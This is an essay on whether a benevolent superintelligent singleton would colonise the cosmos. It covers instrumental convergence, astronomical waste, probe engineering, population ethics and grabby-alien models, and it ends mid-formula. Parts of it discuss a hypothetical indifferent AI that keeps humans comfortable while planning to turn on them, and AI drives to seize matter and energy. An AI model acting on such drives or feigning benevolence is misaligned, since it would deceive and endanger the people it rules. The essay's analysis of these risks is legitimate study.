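# Whether a benevolent superintelligence would also expand across the cosmos

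## Two kinds of ruler, and what expansion would involve

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial agent that far exceeds every human at prediction, planning and working out the means to its ends. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might therefore care about human welfare, or only about the decimals of pi. Bostrom calls a superintelligence a "singleton" if it has no significant rivals and can therefore set policy for the whole world alone. He expects a singleton with almost any final goal to take as much of the universe as it can reach. It is less clear that a singleton that cares about people would do the same.

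Two imaginary superintelligences each rule over humans who live in reasonable comfort and watch spacecraft leave for other stars. The first is a benevolent steward, whose final aims include the good of those it rules, and perhaps the good of all beings that could exist. The second is an indifferent keeper, which keeps humans alive although its final aims have nothing to do with their good. Bostrom allows that promoting human welfare could, in the right circumstances, be the best available way to calculate more decimals of pi, but he adds that an agent with that aim would turn on people as soon as the circumstances changed. People who don't know which ruler they live under therefore have reason to ask whether a steward would launch the same spacecraft. If only a keeper would, the launches show that their ruler is indifferent to their good and could turn on them.

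Expansion here means taking control of matter and energy beyond the solar system, star by star and galaxy by galaxy. It includes claiming resources and using them, which can happen separately. Claiming a resource means gaining control of it and keeping others out, while using it means converting it into something else, usually irreversibly. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of travel between galaxies, describes a case of claiming with almost no use, in which a civilization wants nothing from other galaxies but fears what breakaway groups might do there. It sends "police probes" ahead of those groups to stay unobtrusively in place and prevent unauthorized changes. The civilization would then control galaxies that still looked untouched.

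A benevolent ruler might care only about the humans who exist, or it might care about every being that could exist, including people who will never live unless someone makes room for them. For existing humans, the solar system is already very large. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off some 30 trillion times as much. A ruler that also cares about possible people would see an unused star as a place where good lives could have gone on. An argument for expansion that succeeds with this ruler can therefore fail with one that cares only about living humans.

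### Why an indifferent keeper would expand

The reasoning about the keeper does not depend on greed or a taste for conquest. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro expects an agent that can predict the results of its actions to choose those it believes most likely to meet its goals. From this he derived several tendencies that he expected in almost any advanced system, including drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. A later restatement of his argument, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot has no interest in wealth, but more computing power would improve its game, and money would buy chess books and tutors. It also does better to get these resources early, because it can then use them for longer and stop others from using them.

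Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Matter and energy are the clearest examples, because an agent with mature technology could turn them into computers, defenses, backups, living beings or paperclips.

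The other half of Bostrom's argument is that an agent able to build a self-replicating probe could acquire a large part of the universe with one successful launch. Such a probe is a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from local material and sends them onward. With so little effort required, even a marginal gain is worth having. Bostrom argues that an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet also has a reason to harvest the stars, since it could use the resources to build computers that plan the planet's affairs more exactly and to keep strengthening the planet's defenses. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, go on gathering resources to check its count again and again, provided that checking didn't use up anything it cared about. The argument also holds for an agent that puts little value today on a star it would acquire in 100 million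 years, because it discounts the resources needed to send the probe then just as heavily.

Bostrom attached conditions to this thesis. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap probes or arrives after others have taken the accessible resources. A singleton might also refuse to develop a technology because one of its final values forbids it, because it has promised not to, or because it fears that rebels would turn the technology against it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis itself.

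The argument also applies to a benevolent agent. In a passage that appears in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that building a galaxy full of happy beings takes matter and energy, just as making paperclips does. A steward devoted only to living humans is, for these purposes, an agent that cares about one small planet, so Bostrom's remarks about planning and defense apply to it unchanged. Such a steward would stay at home only if it valued something that expansion would damage, or considered a drawback that a keeper ignores.

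### From one planet to other galaxies

The resources needed for expansion depend partly on physics. Armstrong and Sandberg studied this in detail, asking whether a civilization with the resources of one solar system could send probes to every galaxy within reach.

Their probe carries only a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds whatever else it needs, because sending a fleet of settlers would take far too many resources. They set an upper limit of 500 tons for the replicator's mass, based on a detailed 1980 design that would have taken 500 years to copy itself, but their working figure is 30 grams. They defend the smaller figure by pointing to the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a very large factory for making more acorns. Memory is no obstacle at this scale, since DNA already stores close to 10²¹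 bits per gram.

To collect solar power, Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking the planet Mercury apart and turning about half of it into thin mirrors orbiting the Sun, an arrangement known as a Dyson swarm. The work would begin with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Those panels would power the mining of material for more collectors, which would power more mining. Assuming a five-year delay between mining material and putting a finished collector in orbit, they calculate that taking the planet apart would take 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

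The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns or lasers, which throw the probes outward at half the speed of light or more. Rockets would be a wasteful way to start the trip, because a rocket has to accelerate its own fuel. The probe does need one to stop, however, and this is where mass becomes a problem. If the replicator has mass m₁ and the rocket's exhaust leaves at a fraction u of light speed, then the mass m₀ that the probe must have before braking from speed v is

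m₀ = m₁ × exp( artanh(v/c) / u )

where c is the speed of light. For a fusion rocket Armstrong and Sandberg take u to be 0.084. Stopping 30 grams from half of light speed then takes a probe of about 20 kilograms. From 80% of light speed it takes 13,600 kilograms, and from 99% more than a trillion. They therefore pair each kind of rocket with a speed from which it can reasonably stop. In the table, launch time means how long the launches would take if they consumed everything that the swarm collects.

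| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

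The six hours in the paper's title refer to the fusion case with the small replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a society spread over a few stars could power the launches many times over with spare energy, so it would not have to suspend its other activities. Even with the heaviest replicator, the launches would require some thousands of years' worth of sunlight, which is very little compared with a journey lasting billions of years.

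The probes fly directly to their targets instead of hopping from star to star because, apart from the risk of collision, reaching a far galaxy takes longer but no more resources than reaching a near one. On arrival, each replicator builds its own power supply and sends probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations of machines are enough to reach nearly every star. Having few generations matters to any ruler that wants its distant machines to keep its aims, since those aims could drift each time a machine is copied.

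### What nobody has built

Most of this equipment does not exist. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce, under their own control, anything that occurs in nature, and to automate any task that a person can perform. The replicator depends on both assumptions. No one has built a machine that can run on an asteroid's resources and copy itself there, mined another planet, launched an object at half the speed of light, or flown a fusion or antimatter rocket. Ord adds that a craft traveling between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years and still be able to slow down and found an outpost.

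Some of these gaps threaten the conclusion more than others. The energy supply has a wide margin. If the swarm worked ten times worse than planned, collecting the energy would take sixty hours instead of six. Armstrong and Sandberg name the rockets and the dust between galaxies as the weakest parts of the design, and the mathematics supports this, because both enter the calculation through an exponential. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy an unshielded probe. They estimate that roughly 31 probes must set out for one to survive the longest trips, and they plan for 40. With ten times as much dust, the number needed would be 31 to the tenth power, close to a thousand trillion probes for a single galaxy. Shielding, or braking against a galaxy's magnetic field, might ease these problems, but the calculation includes neither.

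Armstrong and Sandberg speak loosely of such machines arriving in the next few millennia. Others expect AI to bring them sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges that would follow. A ruling superintelligence would be the extreme case of such AI.

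### The limit on reach, and the price of waiting

Even a perfect probe could not reach every galaxy. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, and under the standard model of cosmology, distances between them will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, because the space left to cross grows too quickly as it travels. Ord calculates that this light can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. He calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle see today.

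That is the upper limit for the reachable universe, the set of galaxies that a probe launched now could ever reach. A probe travelling at a steady 10% of light speed covers a tenth of the distance and, since volume grows with the cube of distance, has access to a thousandth of the matter. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes reach about a fifth of Ord's total. This is partly because their probes coast after launch, and the expansion of space slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes, so they get about 13 billion light years out. The rest of the difference comes from the galaxy counts, since Armstrong and Sandberg assume 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord uses a newer estimate that implies about 400 billion.

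The reachable region shrinks by about one light year in radius every year, and Ord puts the loss at three galaxies a year. That is enormous in absolute terms, and Bostrom has tried to count the lives these losses represent, but it is about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies still reachable. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with our own, would still be reachable. These percentages hardly depend on the speed of the probes.

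Ord concludes that there is little physical reason to rush. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the probes' speed, the odds of success or the quality of what a civilization does in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. By the same arithmetic, a ruler that deliberated for 10,000 years before launching anything would lose about two millionths of its eventual territory. The calculation assumes that the universe is otherwise lifeless, so nobody else is competing for the same galaxies.

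It also depends on the standard model being right about dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that drives the acceleration. In that model the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density is exactly −1, and the measurements available to Ord agreed with that value to within about 10%. If the ratio were above −1/3, the stretching of space would not accelerate, and a probe could pass any number of galaxies given enough time.

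On the standard model, a ruler faces a deadline for claiming resources but can wait far longer to use them, and Ord describes a reason why it might. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years its background radiation would be a trillionth as warm as today, so the same store of energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting would be useful. Starlight would go to waste in the meantime, but stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so the loss would be minor for a ruler that found a way to get energy from even a modest share of the remaining mass.

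## The case that concern for future people requires expansion

In the best-known moral argument for expansion, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) points out that stars are now giving off energy that an advanced civilization could have used to support people with worthwhile lives. The title refers to the good lives that never exist because resources in space go unused.

The argument has three premises:

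1. An advanced civilization could use the resources of other stars to support an enormous number of people.
2. Those people would have lives worth living.
3. Each good life adds to the value of the world, and it adds no less because many other people exist or because it comes late.

If all three are true, leaving the stars unused means losing an enormous amount of value. To conclude that a steward should expand, one must also assume that it ought to prevent such a loss when it can.

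### How many lives

Bostrom restricts his count to the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, and puts the number of its stars at about 10¹³, or ten trillion. His main estimate assumes that human minds could run on computers. A machine built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a mind might take 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, with little extra for convincing surroundings. The number of minds that could run at the same time is then

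10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each mind lives for about a century, a century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay prevents roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He adds a lower figure for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and every second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ lives.

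The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, entirely because they assume different numbers of people per star. The digital estimate assumes 10²⁵ minds around each star, and dividing the Sun's output among that many gives each about 38 watts, somewhat more than a living brain uses. The biological estimate is very cautious, since the same division gives each person well over a thousand times the power that all of humanity uses today. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, calculates from the Sun's energy that the solar system alone could support about 20 quintillion biological humans, 2 billion times as many as Bostrom assumes per star.

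The number of operations per star is the least reliable input because it comes from an unpublished manuscript about planet-sized computers. But even if the true number were a million times lower, the digital estimate would still be 10³² lives per century.

For a superintelligence deciding whether to expand beyond the solar system, most of these inputs cancel out, because ten trillion similar stars can support about ten trillion times as many people as one star, whatever that number is. A superintelligence that stayed could still create a very large future population, which Newberry puts at around 10²⁷ lives, assuming that settlement lasts some 2.5 billion years. But it would give up almost all the lives that expansion could make possible, whether or not minds can run on computers.

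The astronomer Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, reached a much higher figure than Bostrom, about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century. He assumed that a civilization could power computers with 10% of the light that the supercluster's stars radiate in that time. The computers would run at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the universe's background radiation, where processing a bit takes very little energy. He then divided the number of bits they could process by 10²³, an estimate of the complexity of one human being in bits, to get the number of lives. Bostrom preferred not to rely on an earlier version of this calculation, because no known technology comes close to using energy so efficiently and he wanted a lower bound.

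Ćirković's calculation also leaves out how long a life lasts. Running a mind for a century at Bostrom's rate takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If each operation used up one bit, Ćirković's total would be about 3,000 times smaller, or roughly 10⁴³.

All these numbers count people who could exist, and the expected number is lower. Newberry reports that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* raised the possible total, over the whole future, to at least 10³⁵ biological lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital people are included. Newberry estimates the expected number at about 10³⁰, after allowing for futures in which humanity never leaves Earth. A steward that can already launch probes would largely decide how close the actual number comes to the possible one. If it never launched any, far more would be lost than through a delay. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use that phrase for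 this larger loss.

### Which views of value lead to the stars

Bostrom wrote mainly for utilitarians, who judge actions by the welfare they produce, but he argued that many other people should agree about the loss. He thought it was enough to believe both that value adds up across people, so that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also happy, and that it makes no difference when the welfare occurs.

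Neither condition depends on what makes a life go well. Some people think only pleasure matters, while others include close relationships, good character, self-expression and the appreciation of beauty. A larger population living good lives would have more of all these things. A steward with a broad idea of human flourishing therefore has the same reason to expand as one that cares only about pleasure, provided it counts each new person's flourishing in full.

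Bostrom also thinks that value need not be completely additive. He gives the example of diversity, which might grow more slowly as the population increases. Suppose a steward scores worlds by adding points for diversity and welfare. Diversity is worth 99 points when ten billion people live around one star, and can never be worth more than 100. Welfare adds one point for every ten billion people, so with one star settled it supplies only 1% of the score. If the steward settles ten trillion stars in the same way, diversity is still worth at most 100 points, but welfare is worth ten trillion. Even a small additive part eventually outweighs everything else, unless it also levels off.

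His claim that the argument can tolerate "some degree" of discounting needs qualifying, because even a tiny annual rate can greatly weaken the case for settling distant galaxies. A steward that valued welfare one millionth less for each year of delay would take only about a tenth off a life lived 100,000 years from now, so it would still have a strong reason to settle the Milky Way. But a life 50 million years away, about how long light takes to reach the center of the supercluster, would lose all but one part in 5 × 10²¹ of its value, which far outweighs the ten-trillion-fold gain in stars. The steward might still send probes if they took almost no resources, but it wouldn't regard leaving the distant galaxies unsettled as an enormous loss.

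### The total view and its cost

The simplest view that meets both conditions is the total view, which holds that an outcome is better if it contains a greater sum of welfare. *The Repugnant Conclusion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a slightly broader version by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which the best outcome contains the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. Parfit showed that if only the total matters, enough additional people can make up for any loss in the quality of each life. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, we can then imagine a better world with far more people, all with lives barely worth living. Parfit could not accept this result, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion.

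The problem also affects some people who reject utilitarianism. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out that it doesn't depend on treating welfare as the only thing that matters. Adopting richer ideas of flourishing, as Bostrom does, therefore doesn't by itself avoid the problem.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues for it using three imaginary worlds, in which a life is worth living if its welfare level is above zero.

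| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A because it benefits everyone in A and adds people who are glad to be alive. He says Z is better than A+ because it has the same people, with higher total and average welfare, distributed more equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Repeating the argument with larger numbers leads to Parfit's conclusion.

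Opponents usually attack the step from A to A+. Huemer replies that everyone who would live in either world has a selfish reason to prefer A+. The additional people would rather have a life at level 1 than no life, and the original million gain a point, so even someone who ignores merely possible people should prefer A+.

Someone who cares only about the original million people can still resist the argument as a whole, since going directly from A to Z would reduce those people's welfare from 100 to 3. They would prefer A+ to A, Z to A+ once the additional people exist, and A to Z. Huemer considers these circular preferences irrational because someone who held them would pay a small fee for each exchange and end up back in the world where they started.

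He also gives reasons to distrust the feeling that Z is worse. People comparing the worlds tend to imagine living in each, which ignores how many others get to live. They also can't picture very large numbers, so a billion people feel much like a million. These explanations weaken the intuition but don't prove it false, and Huemer's three steps rely on intuitions too. The question remains open, but *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 researchers, states that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the conclusion.

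The Repugnant Conclusion is a weaker objection to the case for expansion than to the total view, because it concerns a trade in which more people exist but each has a worse life. A steward with ten trillion stars could create many more people without making anyone's life worse. One can reject a vast population of lives barely worth living while believing that a second population of excellent lives would make the world better. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, notes that the total view need not favor the largest possible population in practice.

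Still, the humans under a steward have reason to care whether it holds the total view. Such a steward would give their resources to new people whenever that produced more total welfare. In Huemer's example, it would lower the welfare of the original million people from 100 to 3. Expansion would give the steward more resources to distribute, but that wouldn't protect the existing humans if other people could get more welfare from the resources they live on.

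### Existing people who live for billions of years

On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, so leaving a star unused deprives no possible person of anything. Bostrom argued that someone with this view might still want humanity to settle the stars, for the sake of people alive now.

He first supposed that no living person would survive long enough to use many of these resources. Human extinction would then matter because it would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. This would be a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, and settling the stars would have no special importance.

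But Bostrom thought it unwise to be so sure. Medical advances might stop and reverse aging, or technology might suddenly accelerate within people's lifetimes. Because technological forecasts often fail, he argued against giving these developments less than about a 1% chance. Those who survived could use material resources to expand their minds and prolong their subjective lifespans, meaning the amount of life they experience regardless of how much clock time passes. They might live for billions of subjective years in extremely good conditions. If more resources keep improving such a life at the same rate, even a 1% chance of it has an astronomically large expected benefit.

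This reasoning gives a person-affecting utilitarian a reason for speed that someone who holds the total view lacks. To benefit people alive today, the necessary technology has to arrive before they die, so a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk of death from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. A steward able to cure aging would remove most of this pressure, because the people it rules could wait. The rest of the argument would depend on whether those people could benefit from the resources of other stars.

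Bostrom's own figures suggest that long life alone would not require those resources. A billion subjective years of thought at 10¹⁷ operations per second takes about 3 × 10³³ operations. Giving eight billion people that much would take about 2.5 × 10⁴³, which the computer he imagines around a single star could perform in 25 seconds. Individual minds might not be able to run that fast, but if eight billion people shared the Sun's output equally, each could have the computing power of about 10¹⁵ human minds. Only someone who would benefit from an even larger mind, or who wanted to outlive the Sun, would need another star.

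The argument therefore requires that one person keep benefiting from additional resources on an enormous scale. Bostrom admitted that ordinary wealth doesn't work this way, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less. But he argued that future technology might offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, and that nobody has shown that the value of health and mental power must level off sharply.

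Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a more cautious position on lifespan. Most people, he suggests, may value an additional ten years more when they expect to live for 30 than when they expect to live for 1,390. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. He represents this attitude with a standard formula in which the value u of x years of life, adjusted for their quality, is

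u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ measures how quickly additional years lose value. From research in health economics he takes a typical value of 0.26. Apart from the other assumptions in his model, this makes a life of 1,400 years about 14 times as valuable as one of 40 years, although it is 35 times as long.

Under this formula, each additional year adds less value than the last, but the total has no ceiling. If ten trillion times the resources gave a person ten trillion times as many good years, their life would still be about four billion times as valuable. With γ above 1, the total approaches a ceiling, and someone who already had the use of a star would gain almost nothing from another. Whether vastly more resources would make a life much more valuable therefore depends on γ. The value of 0.26 comes from choices about ordinary human lifespans, so it is weak evidence about a mind a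 trillion times larger than any that has existed.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on how to improve the long-term future, argues that the benefit of additional spending on oneself usually falls rapidly, but that some people might want to live as long as possible or collect cosmic resources as others collect stamps. Competition could also make people keep wanting more resources. One person who wants to be the richest can be satisfied once they are ahead, but if many people want this, they will always need more to get ahead of each other.

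A benevolent superintelligence that served living people would have good reason to expand if even a few of them kept benefiting from more resources and nobody else was harmed. It would have much less reason to help people compete for status, because it can't make everyone the richest.

### From a loss to a duty

Even if an unused star is a loss of value, a steward doesn't necessarily have to prevent it. A guardian who looks after three children has a duty to keep them safe and help them flourish, but no duty to have a fourth, even if the fourth child would be happy. Similarly, a steward might agree that a universe full of good lives would be better and still regard its task as protecting the people who exist.

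Bostrom argues that standard utilitarians must treat successful space settlement as an overriding goal, but should care much more about whether it happens than how soon. He says that views combining utilitarian ideas with others "might or might not" lead to the same result. A superintelligence that accepts a duty to produce as much value as possible is ethically committed to expanding, but one that also recognizes rights, promises or limits on its authority may not be.

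Some philosophers would reject an earlier step in the argument, the idea that the world as a whole can lose value. Huemer discusses Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that nothing is simply good. A thing can be a good pen, or good for a particular person, but they thought it made no sense to call the world as a whole better or worse. If they were right, an unused star would be a loss only if it was a loss to someone. Huemer answers that he understands what it means to ask which of two populations would be better "from the point of view of the universe", even when nobody in particular would benefit. His reply won't persuade anyone who finds the question meaningless, and a steward who finds it meaningless could care deeply about people without recognizing astronomical waste.

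Ćirković connects unused resources to expansion in another way. He conjectures that an intelligent community will tend to maximize its total number of observer-moments (short stretches of conscious experience) because it needs them to pursue any other goal. He calls this highly uncertain and uses it only as a working hypothesis. It is weak support for a duty to expand, because people need some experience to make music or discover theorems, but it doesn't follow that they should want as much as possible.

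Ćirković also shows that expansion is urgent only if resources are limited. He imagines a civilization that believes its universe will always offer more energy and room. Its people see no reason to hurry into space, and they devote themselves to art, personal development and the quality of life. Then their astronomers discover that the expansion of space is accelerating and will cut them off from most of the universe. Their values haven't changed, but anyone who wants as much conscious life as possible now has to start settling early, because delay reduces how much life there can be.

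A steward that accepts the duty would have to do more than claim a star to prevent waste, because a claimed star loses energy as quickly as an unclaimed one. The waste ends only when the steward uses the star to support good lives or stores its resources for that purpose. On this argument, claiming a star is valuable because it makes those uses possible.

### Whether the new lives would be good

The case also depends on future lives being worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption. Most people think that typical human lives are already worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least the minimal conditions for a good life. But being able to provide good lives doesn't guarantee that anyone will. A steward would, by definition, want its subjects to live well, but it might fail to control what happened many light years away.

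The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that expansion would have terrible results. People who settled different regions would evolve into separate species, with their own politics and religions. These species would live in permanent fear of one another and often go to war. Torres also expected that, among so many beings, somebody would run computer simulations full of suffering minds or fill new planets with wild animals that lived in misery. If such lives outnumbered the good ones, settling more stars would make the universe worse.

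*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply to Torres, disputes most of this. It mainly argues that human aggression and tribal loyalty come from natural selection. Beings that could copy and redesign themselves would no longer be subject to the same pressures, so there is little reason to expect them to behave like warring tribes. The reply also rejects Torres's suggestion that they might have weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy and take tens of millions of years. Torres's argument about simulated suffering also leaves out the simulations that would contain happy lives. And if humans stayed at home, wild animals would continue to suffer on Earth and on any other inhabited planets.

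The point about weapons is convincing, but the argument about aggression is much weaker. Agents don't need inherited anger to fight over resources. Omohundro and Bostrom expect artificial agents with very different goals to seek matter and energy, which could bring them into conflict. The reply's own example is a form of natural selection among beings that are no longer biological. The reply expects an agent that wants to build as many spaceships as possible to defeat one that wants paperclips, then fill the universe with its own values.

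Distance would make such conflicts hard to prevent. The reply notes that messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and would take years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to the delays ancient empires managed. Messages would take millennia to cross a galaxy and millions of years to travel between galaxies. The reply concedes that expansion over these larger distances could have some of the consequences Torres predicts. Nearly all of the ten trillion stars in Bostrom's calculation are that far away.

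Torres's argument mainly concerns settlers who become independent of one another. A steward could avoid this problem by placing a copy of itself in every distant settlement, if the copies reliably kept its aims. Every settlement would then have a permanent ruler, and the steward would be responsible for making life good under that ruler. If it couldn't trust its copies, it would have reason to settle only as far as it could still correct their mistakes.

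## The case that rivals give a benevolent ruler reason to claim space early

Ord's finding that delay loses very little assumes that nobody else wants the same galaxies. If other civilizations are also spreading through space, a benevolent steward that leaves a galaxy alone may be leaving it to them, and they might have claimed it by the time the steward changed its mind.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how near such rivals might be. It studies "grabby" civilizations, which expand in every direction at a steady speed, visibly change the space they hold, and keep it unless another grabby civilization takes it. Nobody has observed one, so the estimate relies on indirect evidence from the history of life on Earth, when humans appeared, and how the night sky looks.

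### Why humanity looks early

The model starts from an idea that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Suppose that dead matter must pass through a series of steps before it produces an advanced civilization. A step is "hard" if it would take, on average, far longer than a planet stays habitable, so that almost every planet fails. If a planet stays habitable for T years and must complete n hard steps with average waiting times a₁ to aₙ, its chance of finishing in time is approximately

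P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Each step contributes a small factor T/a, and n! appears because the steps must happen in the right order. Longer waiting times make success rarer, but how steeply the chance rises with time depends on the number of steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

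Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n. On the few planets that succeed, hard steps are evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others. If e hard steps happened during the 5.4 billion years in which Earth can support complex life, the average interval, counting the time left over at the end, is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues take six as a cautious middle value and consider anything from three to twelve plausible. Two intervals from one planet are very little data, and the time life took to appear could indicate anywhere from 6 to 26 steps, depending on when life began.

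If the power law holds, humanity appeared puzzlingly early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so planets around small stars should have a far better chance of producing advanced life than Earth did. With six hard steps and planets that can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, today falls within the first 1% of the dates at which advanced life should appear. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, today falls within roughly the first 11%.

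Grabby civilizations would explain humanity's early date by setting a deadline. Once they fill the universe, no new civilization can arise and look out on empty space. Observers who see empty space must therefore live before the deadline, and humanity's date is ordinary for them.

### Three parameters and the observations behind them

In the model, the chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is

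(t/k)ⁿ

unless another civilization has already taken the region. The constant k sets how common these civilizations are. Together with n and the speed of expansion s, it determines the whole statistical pattern of who arises where and when.

| Parameter | Observation used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power n | Timing of life's history on Earth | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Rate constant k | Humans appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | For n = 6, half of all origins fall 15 to 21 billion years after it |
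| Speed s | No alien territory is visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

To estimate k, Hanson and colleagues treat our own date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization, a method that works even if humans never become one. They compare it to seeing how things bounce on an unfamiliar planet and judging that you could jump 1.3 meters there. You would learn something about the planet's gravity even if you never jumped.

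The speed estimate uses a selection effect. If a civilization begins expanding a billion light years away, its light reaches us after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. If it travels at half the speed of light, its probes arrive a billion years after its light, and anyone living here in the meantime can see it coming. At 99% of light speed, the gap is only about ten million years. In the model, grabby civilizations hold between a third and a half of the universe at a typical starting date. If they were slow, we should see huge patches of altered sky. Since we don't, they must be fast if they exist at all, and speeds below a third of light speed fit the evidence badly.

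"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" simulates millions of possible starting points for civilizations and removes those that lie inside an earlier civilization's territory. It estimates that grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The speed of expansion doesn't affect the time until a meeting, because in the model faster civilizations also start proportionally farther apart. The range of times comes from uncertainty about the number of hard steps and about how early humanity comes among such civilizations. The middle half of the simulated first meetings falls between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years from now with six hard steps, and between 0.2 and 0.9 billion with twelve.

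The estimates of long waits are less reliable than those of short ones because they come from cases in which humanity is among the first civilizations. In those cases, a simple power law is a poorer match for the more realistic history of stars and planets used to check it.

### How soon is early?

If this model is right, a steward could never hold most of the reachable universe. Even 30 million galaxies are only about 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord estimates are within reach. If the steward stayed at home, its neighbors would eventually take its share too. They would reach the solar system in 400 million to 4 billion years, about twice the time two expanding civilizations would take to meet.

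Rivals also make delay more expensive. Suppose two civilizations expand toward each other at equal speed and would meet after T years. If one of them launches d years late, the border moves toward it by half the distance its probes cover in d years. It loses a fraction d/(2T) of its radius in that direction. If its neighbors were equally close on every side, the lost share of its volume would be about

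3d / (2T)

for short delays. With T between 200 million and 2 billion years, a one-year delay costs between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion. That is roughly 4 to 40 times Ord's figure for a universe without rivals, but it is still tiny. Ten thousand years of deliberation would cost at most 0.0075% of the territory, and a million years less than 1%. A delay of 100 million years could cost more than half.

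A steward facing distant rivals would therefore have good reason to launch within the next million years but very little reason to launch this century. It might even gain territory by waiting for better probes. Olson's *Capturing the cosmos* compares probes travelling at 50% and 51% of light speed. The faster ones reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years earlier, so the slower ones would still arrive later even with a head start of a millennium.

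### What a steward gains by claiming

Whether the steward should want the territory depends on what would happen to it otherwise. Let V(us) be the value that results if the steward claims a resource, V(them) the value that results if others take it, and p the chance that others take it if the steward doesn't. If an unclaimed and unused resource has a value of zero, then

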